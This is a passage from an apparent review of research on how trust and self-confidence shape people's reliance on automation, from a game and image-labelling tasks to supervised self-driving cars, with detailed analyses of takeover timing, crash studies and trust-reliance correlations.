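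| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | About 50% | 89% |

The rule that people compare trust with self-confidence predicts that they will use automation most when trust is high and self-confidence is low, and equally often when both are high and when both are low. The model contradicts both predictions. It predicted players' choices with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the simple rule, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

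The comparison favours the model because it had 152 adjustable parameters and information from each player's earlier games, while the simple rule used only the two ratings. The bottom left cell is also doubtful. When the researchers sorted players by the players' own ratings, those who reported high trust mostly used the assistant, including those with low self-confidence. The model's "high trust" is partly inferred from players' choices, so it may not match what they reported.

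The wording of the self-confidence question may explain why confident players used the assistant so much. Williams and colleagues defined self-confidence as confidence in one's own powers and abilities, and did not ask how well players would do without the assistant. Someone who had just played well with the assistant on could report high confidence and sensibly leave the assistant on.

Players' self-confidence did follow their results. It was about 8 points lower after a game with one collision than after a game with none, and about 25 points lower after a game with five. Trust in the assistant had no clear relation to the number of collisions. This suggests that players mostly blamed themselves, although the analysis also included games played without the assistant, where the collisions were the player's fault.

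In the model, players with low trust and low self-confidence almost always moved to high trust after doing worse, while their self-confidence stayed low. Williams and colleagues infer that these players blamed themselves. When the same players improved with an assistant that reduced their input, their trust also rose and their self-confidence stayed low, so they seemed to credit the assistant rather than themselves.

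By contrast, players who started with high trust had a more than 90% chance of moving to low trust, whatever their self-confidence, if they did worse with an assistant that left their input roughly unchanged or amplified it. These accounts of credit and blame are interpretations of changes in the model's states. The researchers did not ask players whom they held responsible or test whether players' self-confidence matched their skill without the assistant.

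### What drivers think of their driving

There is less evidence on drivers. Miele (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Trust and Self-confidence in Automation*, asked 314 people to read descriptions of driving with different levels of automation. Their confidence in their driving predicted their trust at Level 1, where the car either steers or controls its speed, but not both. Average trust fell as the level of automation rose. In *Assessing How Driving Self-Efficacy Influences Situational Trust in Driver Assist Technologies*, 101 people read about ten traffic situations, and their trust depended on the combination of the assistance feature and the complexity of the traffic.

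Both studies measured reactions to imagined driving, so they can show that confident and unconfident drivers expect different things from a car, but not which drivers are right.

In surveys, most drivers rate themselves as more skilful than the typical driver, which is the familiar evidence that drivers are overconfident. If "typical" means the median driver, at most half of all drivers can be more skilful than that. But these surveys compare drivers with one another, not with the car. A driver who is better than most may still brake later than the car does, and a less skilled driver may be right to take over when the car misreads a road sign.

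A driver who supervises automation also needs to know how well they monitor it, as well as how well they drive. Monitoring is a separate skill, which can mean watching a car steer for an hour and noticing when it goes wrong. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) studies confidence in monitoring alongside trust from moment to moment. Drivers can judge their ordinary driving from years of experience, but those new to driver assistance have almost no experience of monitoring. If they judge their monitoring by their driving, they may be far too confident in it, even if they are right about how well they drive.

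Feedback might correct people's misjudgments of their own ability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* examines how feedback affects trust and self-confidence when a machine's reliability changes. Feedback is harder to give in a car, because often nobody knows whether a driver who braked early was careful or mistaken.

### Why control makes ability harder to judge

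Skills can fade without practice. A driver who leaves motorway driving to the car for years may become slower or less precise, while their self-confidence still reflects how well they used to drive. Suppose that, in the 100-case example, the person's success rate on the hard cases falls from 70% to 40% without their noticing. They keep taking those cases, and the total drops to 78.5 successes, fewer than the machine would get alone.

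This argument about drivers is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it. Most lasted less than an hour, far too short for skills to fade. A direct test would measure people's driving and their opinion of it before and after months of using automation. Reliance depends on the gap between people's skill and their opinion of it, so a decline in skill would do less harm if drivers knew about it.

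People also seldom see what they would have done themselves. In the logic task, participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, so researchers could compare both with the correct one. When a car brakes for a lorry, the driver learns how the car handled it but not how they would have, because only one of them can control the car at a time.

The missing information affects overconfident and underconfident people differently. The overconfident person in the example takes all 100 cases and makes 30 errors, which gives them a chance to correct their opinion of their own ability. The underconfident person takes none, so they may watch the machine fail in more than half of the hard cases without finding out that they would have done better. Their underconfidence can therefore last indefinitely.

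Real driving also gives overconfident people less chance to learn, because emergencies are rare. A simulator study could supply the missing comparison by asking drivers how well they expect to do, then having each one face matched emergencies with and without automation. This would directly measure how accurately drivers judge their own ability, which the studies of trust and self-confidence in driving described above do not.

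Combining a person's commands with an assistant's also hides the person's ability. The penguin's path depended on both the player's hand movement and the hidden multiplier, so a player with the assistant on could not see what the same movement would have done without help. Players could at least compare by playing a game with the assistant off, but someone whose equipment always adjusts their commands cannot do this.

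Of these three difficulties, combined commands have the most direct evidence, though it is partial. Williams and colleagues measured how self-confidence and trust changed in a task with combined commands, but they inferred how players assigned credit and did not compare the task with a version that kept commands separate. A stronger experiment would give two groups equally effective help, one through blended steering and the other through visible advice, and then ask everyone to predict their score without the help.

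Judging oneself and judging a machine may also be separate abilities. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes work by van Dongen and van Maanen in 2006 on whether people judge their own reliability as accurately as they judge an aid's, and whether practice improves these judgments. For a driver, practice would have to include driving by hand, because watching the car drive itself provides evidence mainly about the car.

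## How well stated trust predicts reliance

Most studies have found only a weak link between how much a person says they trust a machine and how much they rely on it, although average trust and average reliance usually rise together when the machine gets better. If the link for individuals were stronger, a carmaker could use a questionnaire to find the drivers most likely to rely on a system too much, which would be much easier than watching them use it for months.

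### Measuring trust and reliance

In both kinds of task, researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In the most cited one, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale. A newer one, based on Lee and See's work, has separate questions about the machine's performance, process and purpose. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that the two questionnaires measure different things, so two studies of "trust" may not be about the same attitude.

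Measures of reliance depend more on the task than measures of stated trust do. In image classification, researchers count how many of the aid's answers people accept. For example, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* examines screeners using an aid that looks for forbidden items in X-ray images, and calculates separately the share of its alarms and the share of its all-clears that they accept.

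Driving is continuous, so reliance on a car can't be counted answer by answer. *How Can I Trust You?* describes reliance on a Level 3 car as keeping the automation on and monitoring the driving less. Researchers can record how long the automation is on, how often drivers intervene, where they look and how quickly they take over. Ranes and colleagues also recorded whether aviators switched the automation on unprompted or after a prompt. Of the two, switching it on unprompted was more strongly associated with leaving it on for longer.

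People can get the same score on any of these measures without being equally well calibrated. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and two people each accept 80 of its labels.

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who checks every picture | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who accepts labels at random | 64 | 16 | 16 |

Schuler (2024) also warns, in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, that people who can see the right answer will agree more often with a better machine because it is right more often, even if they never rely on it.

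People can also agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice and counting how often they change it.

Time under automation has the same weakness. Two drivers who each leave the system on for 90 minutes of a 100-minute trip get the same score, even if one takes over for roadworks that the system can't handle and the other takes over on clear road. An intervention doesn't always mean distrust either, since a driver may take over just to leave at the next exit.

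### Comparing one person with another

Patton and Wickens reviewed published correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance. The version in Patton's thesis lists 25 correlations from ten publications, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The average is about 0.15, so trust ratings account for about 2% of the variation in reliance.

The thesis gives the average correlation as 0.15 in its results and 0.13 in its discussion. Patton describes it as a weighted average, but 0.15 is the unweighted average of the 25 values. Weighting them by the number of people gives about 0.17. The abstract of the 2024 article calls the correlation "quite low" and gives no figure. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because even a correlation of 0.17 leaves about 97% of the variance in reliance unexplained.

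The split between kinds of task matters more:

| What people did | Correlations | People behind each one | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or disagreed with an aid | 19 | 25 to 360 | −0.22 to 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Ran a simulated process plant | 5 | 6 or 18 | −0.23 to 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Used automatic parking in a car | 1 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The control tasks at the bottom of the table provide too little evidence to show whether trust predicts reliance better or worse there than in classification. The highest correlation in the review, 0.71, comes from six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. The three negative correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 plant study are each based on 18 people. For the parking study, the plausible range is 0.07 to 0.74.

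Only some of the correlations for aids come from still images. Those most similar to the photograph experiments come from baggage X-rays, where six correlations average 0.02 (−0.12 for accepting alarms and 0.16 for accepting all-clears). So even when people judge separate pictures, their stated trust poorly predicts how often they will agree with the machine.

The overall average is less certain for two reasons. Some of the correlations come from the same people, so the list has fewer than 25 independent results. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation with accepting all-clears (0.31) but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation with accepting alarms, and this omission may raise the average.

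Studies outside the list vary just as much. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people received advice on which manoeuvres to make, and trust correlated with following the advice at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other. People who followed the advice more also manoeuvred more safely. Using a good aid may have raised their trust in it, so the correlation could partly reflect the effect of reliance on trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the AI's competence only weakly predicted people's final decisions after adjusting for their initial ones (a standardised effect of 0.21).

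In Ranes and colleagues' flight simulation, neither of two trust ratings predicted aviators' use of the automation. The aviators answered a questionnaire about their trust in automation generally before they started, and another about their trust in this particular automation after each of four five-minute trials. Those with more general trust also reported more trust in the automation they used.

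This is weak evidence that no link exists. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and reliably detecting one of 0.15 would take about 350 people. Each rating also covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators decided separately whether to use it for each of four subtasks. Someone who trusted it with tracking but not with radio messages could not express that in a single score.

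How much people rely on a machine may be especially hard to predict when they distrust it. Participants in *When To Seek Help* (2024) supervised a robot and rated both their trust in it and how much they had relied on it. Reliance ratings varied more among participants with low trust than among those with high trust. Even at the lowest level of trust, the fitted line predicted a reliance rating of 3.27 on an 11-point scale.

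A weak correlation is also roughly what one would expect if people compare their trust with their self-confidence. Suppose that trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person, and that trust affects reliance only through the difference between them. Then

correlation of trust with reliance = *d* × √((1 − *ρ*) / 2)

Here *d* is the correlation between that difference and reliance, and *ρ* is the correlation between trust and self-confidence. In Patton's last experiment, the difference explained about 10% of the variance in use, so *d* is about 0.32. The formula then gives a correlation between trust and reliance of 0.22 if trust and self-confidence are unrelated, and 0.16 if *ρ* is 0.5. Trust can therefore affect everyone's decisions and still predict reliance poorly, because a trust questionnaire doesn't measure self-confidence.

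### Comparing better and worse machines

Trust and reliance are more closely connected when researchers compare machines than when they compare people. Patton found that trust and reliance both consistently rose with the machine's reliability in studies that varied it. According to Patton and Wickens, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

This does not contradict the weak correlation between people, as an invented example with three people shows:

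| | Trust, 70% reliable | Use, 70% reliable | Trust, 90% reliable | Use, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50 | 60% | 70 | 70% |
| Person B | 60 | 50% | 80 | 60% |
| Person C | 70 | 60% | 90 | 70% |

When the machine becomes more reliable, everyone's trust rises by 20 points and everyone's use by 10. But at each level of reliability, trust and use are uncorrelated across the three people. A carmaker with data like these could use trust ratings to predict whether a better system would get more use, but not to find the drivers who use it too much. If researchers pooled all six pairs of numbers, they would get a correlation of 0.56 and might wrongly conclude that people who trust the machine more also use it more.

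The clearest evidence that reliance follows reliability comes from Schuler's meta-analysis at the University of Michigan. It combined 22 studies in which people did one task by hand while an automatic alarm helped with another. When the share of alarms that were true rose by one percentage point, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about 0.74 points. When the share of silences that were correct rose by one point, the share of silences people accepted without checking rose by about 0.89 points.

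People also checked less as the alarms improved. When fewer than about 70% of alarms were true, they were more likely to check an alarm than to follow it blindly. For silences, the threshold was about 60%. Both thresholds are rough, because the data on checking came from only three publications for alarms and two for silences. The meta-analysis did not examine trust, so people may have adjusted their behaviour to the machine's record without their trust changing by the same amount.

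Reliance seems to have changed without a matching change in trust in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, which used a colour-identification task. People answered before and after getting a recommendation, which showed when they switched answers. Reliance rose as the machine got better and fell as it got worse, but trust did not change in either group. Similarly, in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's results followed the machine's changing reliability, but their trust fell whether the machine was improving or deteriorating.

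Ranes and colleagues found that reliability did not predict use either. The aviators used 70%-reliable automation about as much as 90%-reliable automation. The researchers suggest that both were good enough for people handling four subtasks at once.

The type of error can also change reliance without changing trust. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision warning system. When the system was unreliable, it either mostly gave false alarms or mostly missed real dangers, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but people followed alarms more when the system mostly missed dangers, and accepted its silence more when it mostly gave false alarms.

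Both responses are sensible, since an alarm is worth acting on if the system rarely raises false ones. But a single trust score could not have predicted them. A driver might likewise report the same low trust in a car that brakes for shadows and in one that misses stopped vehicles. The driver would have good reason to behave very differently in the two cars, because only the second requires them to be ready to brake at any moment.

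Stated trust can also closely match reliance when neither matches the automation's capability. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked people to monitor two drones at once. When one was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly.

### Trust and where people look

Trust may be a better predictor of how closely people watch a machine than of how much they use it. Patton gives an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, so people who trust a machine more tend to look at it less. Trust would therefore explain about 10% of the variance in monitoring. Patton suggests that gaze may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

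The figure averages only three correlations, two from the same 35 people in a study of automated driving (−0.25 and −0.27) and one from six operators of a simulated plant (−0.41). Patton had first averaged four correlations and got −0.14, then dropped a study in which people could ask for extra information before accepting advice. In that study, people with more trust asked for more information (0.35). Patton reasons that requesting and interpreting information takes more effort than glancing at a display. The distinction is fair, but removing this one study more than doubled the size of the average correlation.

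*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA meta-analysis of three experiments, supports the direction of the result. People looked less at an automated monitoring task when they trusted its performance more. Trust based on how the automation worked, or on what its designers intended, showed no such relation. If this holds in cars, a long run of uneventful drives would reduce monitoring more than a reassuring explanation of the system would.

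Gaze also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked less at an automated task when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under heavier workload looked at the automation less even though they trusted it less. Anyone judging by their gaze would have wrongly concluded that they trusted it more. Similarly, a driver who stops watching the road may trust the car or may have received a text message.

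### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Patton objects that if trust barely predicts what people do, teaching them to trust a machine accurately may not make them use it well. Patton argues that calibrating trust becomes less important when researchers are interested in trust only as a stand-in for use.

Patton answers that trust affects people in other ways. An operator who distrusts a machine but has to use it anyway may be under more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for other work. Two operators could use the same automation equally often but experience the job very differently. In a car, too little monitoring is the greater worry. A driver who keeps the automation on for the whole trip may watch the road closely or hardly at all.

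Trust also seems to influence some decisions about use. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people did a simulated flight task with warning systems that were 90% or 60% reliable. False alarms made people less willing to follow alarms, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was partly because they lost trust. This is stronger evidence that trust matters than a correlation across people between trust and use, because the researchers varied the errors. But they did not vary trust separately, so something else that changed with the errors could have caused the change in behaviour.

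Initial use may depend on trust even more, because newcomers have little else on which to base their decision. Patton cites a study of online shopping by Gefen and colleagues in which trust guided new customers' decisions, while returning customers also considered how useful the shop was. Someone deciding whether to try motorway automation for the first time resembles a new customer. But shopping is very different from driving, and a direct test would need to measure people's trust before their first drive and then record whether they switched the system on.

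Some critics object to calibration as a goal for other reasons. John Lee, who co-wrote Lee and See, has since argued for a broader view. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) write that research has concentrated on calibrating trust to produce appropriate reliance, and that increasingly capable automation calls for a different framing.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that calibration makes sense only for "small-world" problems, where the options, possible outcomes and right answer are all known or knowable. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or even be sure of their goals. In the essay's example, a hiker asks an AI which of two paths to take in fog, with a storm coming. The AI recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker is right to trust the AI's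 estimate of distance, but distance is the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

One reply is that researchers could define good reliance more precisely using decision theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. According to the essay, such definitions work only once someone has settled the options and goals, though calibration is useful for well-defined problems. The essay does not claim that trust is irrelevant.

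Labelling photographs is about as small-world as a task can be, because every picture has a right label. Parts of driving are similar, such as judging whether a car can stay in its lane on a wet motorway. A driver who misjudges this may crash, so calibrated trust remains a sensible goal there. The critique applies better to decisions such as whether a tired driver should set off in fog because the car can do most of the steering. A driver who knows exactly how well the car steers could still decide badly.

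## Supervising driving automation

A car that is already steering itself keeps driving unless the driver steps in, so the driver can rely on it without deciding to, just by doing nothing, whether out of trust, distraction or sleep. To take over in time, the driver has to be watching, notice a problem, decide that the car won't deal with it and take the controls. Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model predicts when people switch automation off, but not whether they do so in time.

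A takeover succeeds if

*n* + *d* + *g* + *m* ≤ *T*

Here *T* is the time between the hazard coming into view and the impact. The driver takes *n* to notice the hazard, *d* to decide what to do and *g* to get hands or feet to the controls, and the manoeuvre takes *m*. Someone labelling photographs mostly has to make the right decision, but a driver who does so can still crash if noticing the hazard, reaching the controls or completing the manoeuvre takes too long.

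### One takeover, second by second

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed drivers' responses to an obstacle on a Swedish test track. Each of 76 people sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. They had to supervise it, as drivers must at Level 2. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car in the lane. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

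| Time to impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 206 m | The object came into view over a crest |
| 8 s | About 155 m | The car in front hid it again |
| 3.5 s | About 70 m | The car in front began to swerve |
| 2.5 s | About 50 m | The object was in full view |
| 1.9 s | About 37 m | The typical driver with low trust started to steer |
| 1.1 s | About 21 m | The typical driver with high trust started to steer |

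A driver who brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h. Drivers therefore had to brake at least 1.2 seconds before they would have hit the object, which left them only 1.3 seconds to start braking once it was in full view. They could still steer around it a little later.

Each step can go wrong even if the driver's overall trust is accurate. A driver may know that the car copes with 999 of every 1,000 hazards and still not know when to look up. The object was first visible for about three seconds, so a driver who glanced at a phone for slightly longer could have missed it.

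A driver who notices the object also has to notice that the car hasn't detected it. The car's behaviour doesn't reveal this until the moment when it would normally have slowed down. A driver who has never seen the car brake for a stationary object doesn't know when that moment is.

The decision is harder than it looks. Suppose that when the car does cope with a hazard, it has started braking by two seconds before impact in 99% of cases. This time, two seconds before impact, it hasn't. The chance that it will still cope is

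(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001) = 0.91

So a driver who has perfectly calibrated trust and draws the right conclusion from the missing braking would still expect the car not to crash. If they gave themselves an 85% chance of avoiding the object and followed the rule of comparing trust with self-confidence, they would leave it to the car. But a 9% risk of a crash is far too high when the alternative is to brake once unnecessarily. The driver should instead compare the consequences of the two mistakes, and has about a second to do it.

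Taking over the controls also requires time, and people can make mistakes doing it. In an earlier experiment on the same track, one participant fell asleep. After the car had stopped itself, the participant was asked to brake but pressed the accelerator.

Trust had the most effect on drivers' decision to act. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before impact respectively. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, those with low trust typically took hold of it 2.4 seconds before impact, compared with 1.2 seconds for those with high trust. The high- and low-trust groups started steering 0.8 seconds apart, in which time the car travels about 16 metres.

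### Watching the road and still crashing

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. Seven never touched the wheel, and ten never steered. Almost all the drivers who crashed were looking at the road for the last two seconds.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues designed the experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* to find out how to prevent such crashes. In the first, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which this time braked by itself for the dummy. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds.

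The researchers then added reminders that appeared when a driver looked away for too long. In the next experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The researchers also told people more about the car's limits, first in a two-page manual and later in a 30-minute class with videos. The class covered objects in the road that the car would not detect. Some participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

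| Information | Reminders | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders changed where people looked and put their hands, but a substantial minority crashed in every group. Among those who had taken the class, nine of the 30 who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were not. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect, since the requirement could plausibly result in anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong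 way.

Most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Pipkorn and colleagues used these ratings to divide the drivers into 46 with high trust and 26 with low trust. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

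That is a much stronger link than the weak correlations between trust and reliance in most studies. One reason may be that the question was about this particular hazard rather than the car in general. Another may be that people answered it when they already knew what they had done. Someone who had failed to steer might report high trust partly to explain why. The ratings therefore can't show how well trust measured beforehand would have predicted the crashes.

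The setting may also have raised the number of crashes. All the participants worked for Volvo, they knew they were in a study, and two test leaders rode with them. Some said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. If participants trusted the test leaders to keep them safe, they might behave differently on a public road.

Still, the class gives reason not to rely on the owner's manual to calibrate drivers' trust. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove with it ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limits that drivers had read about but never encountered on the road tended to disappear from their mental model of the system. Victor and colleagues' participants had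 taken their class at most two weeks before the drive, and half an hour of smooth driving may have outweighed it.

### Where trusting drivers look

Watching the road may not be enough to supervise a self-driving car safely, but drivers who don't watch are even less likely to manage it. Two of the three correlations in Patton's average for trust and monitoring come from a simulator study by Hergeth and colleagues (2016). Its 35 participants worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who trusted the car more tended to check on it less often, and those whose trust increased during the session also checked less as the session went on.

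The change within the session is useful evidence because it compares people with themselves. Comparisons between people are weaker because a restless person may look around a lot whatever they think of the car. That change still doesn't fully establish that trust affected where people looked, since they were also getting used to the simulator and the task. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* likewise found that drivers with more trust watched the road less and gave more attention to a second task. Their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was also lower.

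Drivers can monitor poorly even while looking at the road. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of the test-track drivers, which linked three patterns during the first 30 minutes to later crashes. Some drivers paid little attention to the road ahead, some responded slowly to reminders, and some kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. A camera that only checks whether the driver is facing forward would miss the last group.

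Drivers who notice a hazard in time may still respond late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time to spare, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. The level of automation had little consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazards. This supports the test-track finding that part of the delay comes after the driver has seen the hazard.

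### The value of looking away

At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road, and much of the benefit depends on doing so. Someone who could have read on the way to work but watched the road instead gains little from the automation. This is under-reliance, but a count of unneeded takeovers would not include it because the driver never took over.

Image-labelling studies mostly leave out the benefit of being free to do something other than supervise. Participants who checked every picture lost some time, but they had no other use for it. HRL's scoring system did penalise unneeded takeovers, which gave the classifier's help an artificial value. In a car, the value is real but varies by person and trip. A parent answering an urgent message gains more from looking away than someone watching a film they have already seen.

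*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) measured this benefit and how quickly drivers took over. Twenty-six young drivers in a simulated Level 3 car tapped target circles on a tablet until a voice and an icon prompted them to take over. They were prompted four times, always in the same order, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian. Takeover time was the time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated.

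Trust rose over the first few takeovers, especially among people who started with less trust. Correct taps also increased between the first and third drives, by about one extra tap every 22 seconds. Takeover times didn't clearly change, and they didn't clearly differ between people who started with high trust and those who started with low trust.

The study reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and taps per second, with a probability below 0.1% that chance alone would produce one so strong. With 26 people, that probability would be about 3%, so the researchers seem to have pooled the four ratings from each person and treated them as 104 separate observations. Trust and tapping both rose with practice, so pooling could produce a correlation even if more trusting people were no better at the task. When the researchers compared the high-trust and low-trust groups directly, the difference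 in tapping could easily have been due to chance.

The takeover result also offers limited reassurance. The estimated change from the first takeover to the fourth ranged from 0.2 seconds faster to almost 0.5 seconds slower. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in half a second. The first takeover was for a vehicle and the fourth for a pedestrian, so the comparison can't separate the effect of growing trust from that of the different hazard. A driver's first touch on the brake also doesn't show that they have understood the scene.

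The drivers' trust rose and then settled, which is why the study calls it calibrated, but trust can settle at the wrong level. The car requested every takeover, so the study did not test whether participants would notice if the car failed to request one.

### How an introduction changes a takeover

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), whose result Pipkorn and colleagues compare with their own, tried to change trust directly by giving 40 people introductory information that either promoted or lowered trust in a Level 3 car. The participants then went on a 17-minute simulated motorway drive with three situations in which they could take over. Taking over was optional in the first and third, but in the second they had to do so to avoid hitting an obstacle.

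The people encouraged to trust the car looked less at the road and instruments and more at their second task than the other group did. In the critical situation, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the other group.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the introductions. But the introductions may have changed more than trust, since someone who hears about a car's limits may also learn what to look for. Surprisingly, according to the abstract, the group encouraged to trust the car had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling it when takeover was optional. If that is right, drivers who watch the car less don't necessarily intervene less, and counting interventions would have given the wrong idea of which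 group trusted it more.

The two simulator studies reached different conclusions about whether trust slows takeovers, and differences in their methods could explain why. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, all participants had practised a takeover and been told to respond as quickly as possible. Körber and colleagues deliberately gave participants different expectations. Drivers who trust a car more may be slower to take over mainly when they doubt that they need to.

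Test-track evidence supports that explanation. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that no driver hit the object when a more automated car issued a takeover request before the same event. Those drivers had been free to look away, whereas the drivers who crashed had been supervising. The request made clear who was in charge, and the drivers were driving manually again when they reached the object.

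The crashes in these experiments count as over-reliance only if the drivers would have avoided the object when driving themselves. None of Victor and colleagues' drivers faced the object without automation, so some may have hit it anyway. However, the absence of crashes after a takeover request suggests that most of them could have avoided it.

Drivers need time to return to normal driving even after a successful takeover request. Pipkorn found that drivers paid less attention to the road than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after a request, partly because they were looking at the instruments. *From Overtrust to Distrust* gives typical time budgets of four to seven seconds for such takeovers. So a driver can be steering again and count as having taken over well before their attention has recovered.

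Pipkorn did not find the severe delays after automated driving that simulator studies had reported, and suggests that the test environments and the cars' assumed abilities contributed to the difference. The delay on a road may therefore be shorter than the extra second in Körber and colleagues' experiment. But real cars also fail in ways that Pipkorn's did not, such as failing without a takeover request.

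TU Dresden (2022) describes test drives with failures of that kind. The car drove over a stop line, drifted slowly into the opposite lane or swerved to avoid a falsely detected obstacle, all without a warning. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, an account of takeover tests by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, reports that drivers busy with a second task usually noticed a drift into the oncoming lane very late or not at all. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, so the fault lies in the missing takeover request rather than in the driver's monitoring.

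### Compared with labelling photographs

Of the image-classification findings, the benefit of a well-timed request for help holds up best in driving. HRL's participants missed fewer errors when the classifier requested help at better moments, and Pipkorn's drivers avoided an object that supervising drivers had hit. In both cases, the machine first had to detect that it had reached its limit. If a supervised car misses a stationary vehicle and doesn't detect the miss, it can't request help.

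Time pressure also matters in both kinds of task. Confidence information seemed most useful to the Air Force participants, who had about a second per picture, and a driver may have no more time than that. But the participants could scan 15 pictures in any order and correct the worst errors first, while a driver has to respond to each hazard when it appears.

The finding that people reject errors they can see carries over least to driving. In Ingram and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected 93% of the wrong labels on clear pictures. On the test track, 28% of drivers hit the object even though it was in plain view. People can judge a label as soon as they read it, but a car that hasn't braked yet may still be about to. The photograph task doesn't test whether people can tell a late response from a missing one.

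Drivers tend to check automation less as their trust grows, but some Air Force participants kept checking pictures with green borders even though those labels were always right. Labeling photographs was the participants' only task, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so this difference may come from boredom and competing tasks as much as from driving itself. An experiment could test this by giving people a second task while they label photographs.

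### Crashes on public roads

Crash investigators have found the same problem outside the laboratory. Pipkorn notes that reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from 2017 to 2019 all described disengaged drivers, who for example kept their hands off the wheel for long periods, before crashes in which an assisted driving system had failed to act. The test-track results suggest caution about requiring drivers to hold the wheel as a remedy. Drivers may take their hands off because they expect the car to act, and holding the wheel might not change that expectation.

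*Adaptive automation* reports that the NTSB also wanted manufacturers to restrict automated control to the conditions it was designed for. This would prevent some over-reliance without changing how much drivers trust the system. Many Level 2 cars instead respond to an inattentive driver by handing back control, even though the driver has just shown that they aren't ready for it.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with people who use Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One driver had forgotten to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car had beeped and prompted them to take over. Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A log of disengagements would mix those caused by inattention or clumsiness with those caused by distrust.

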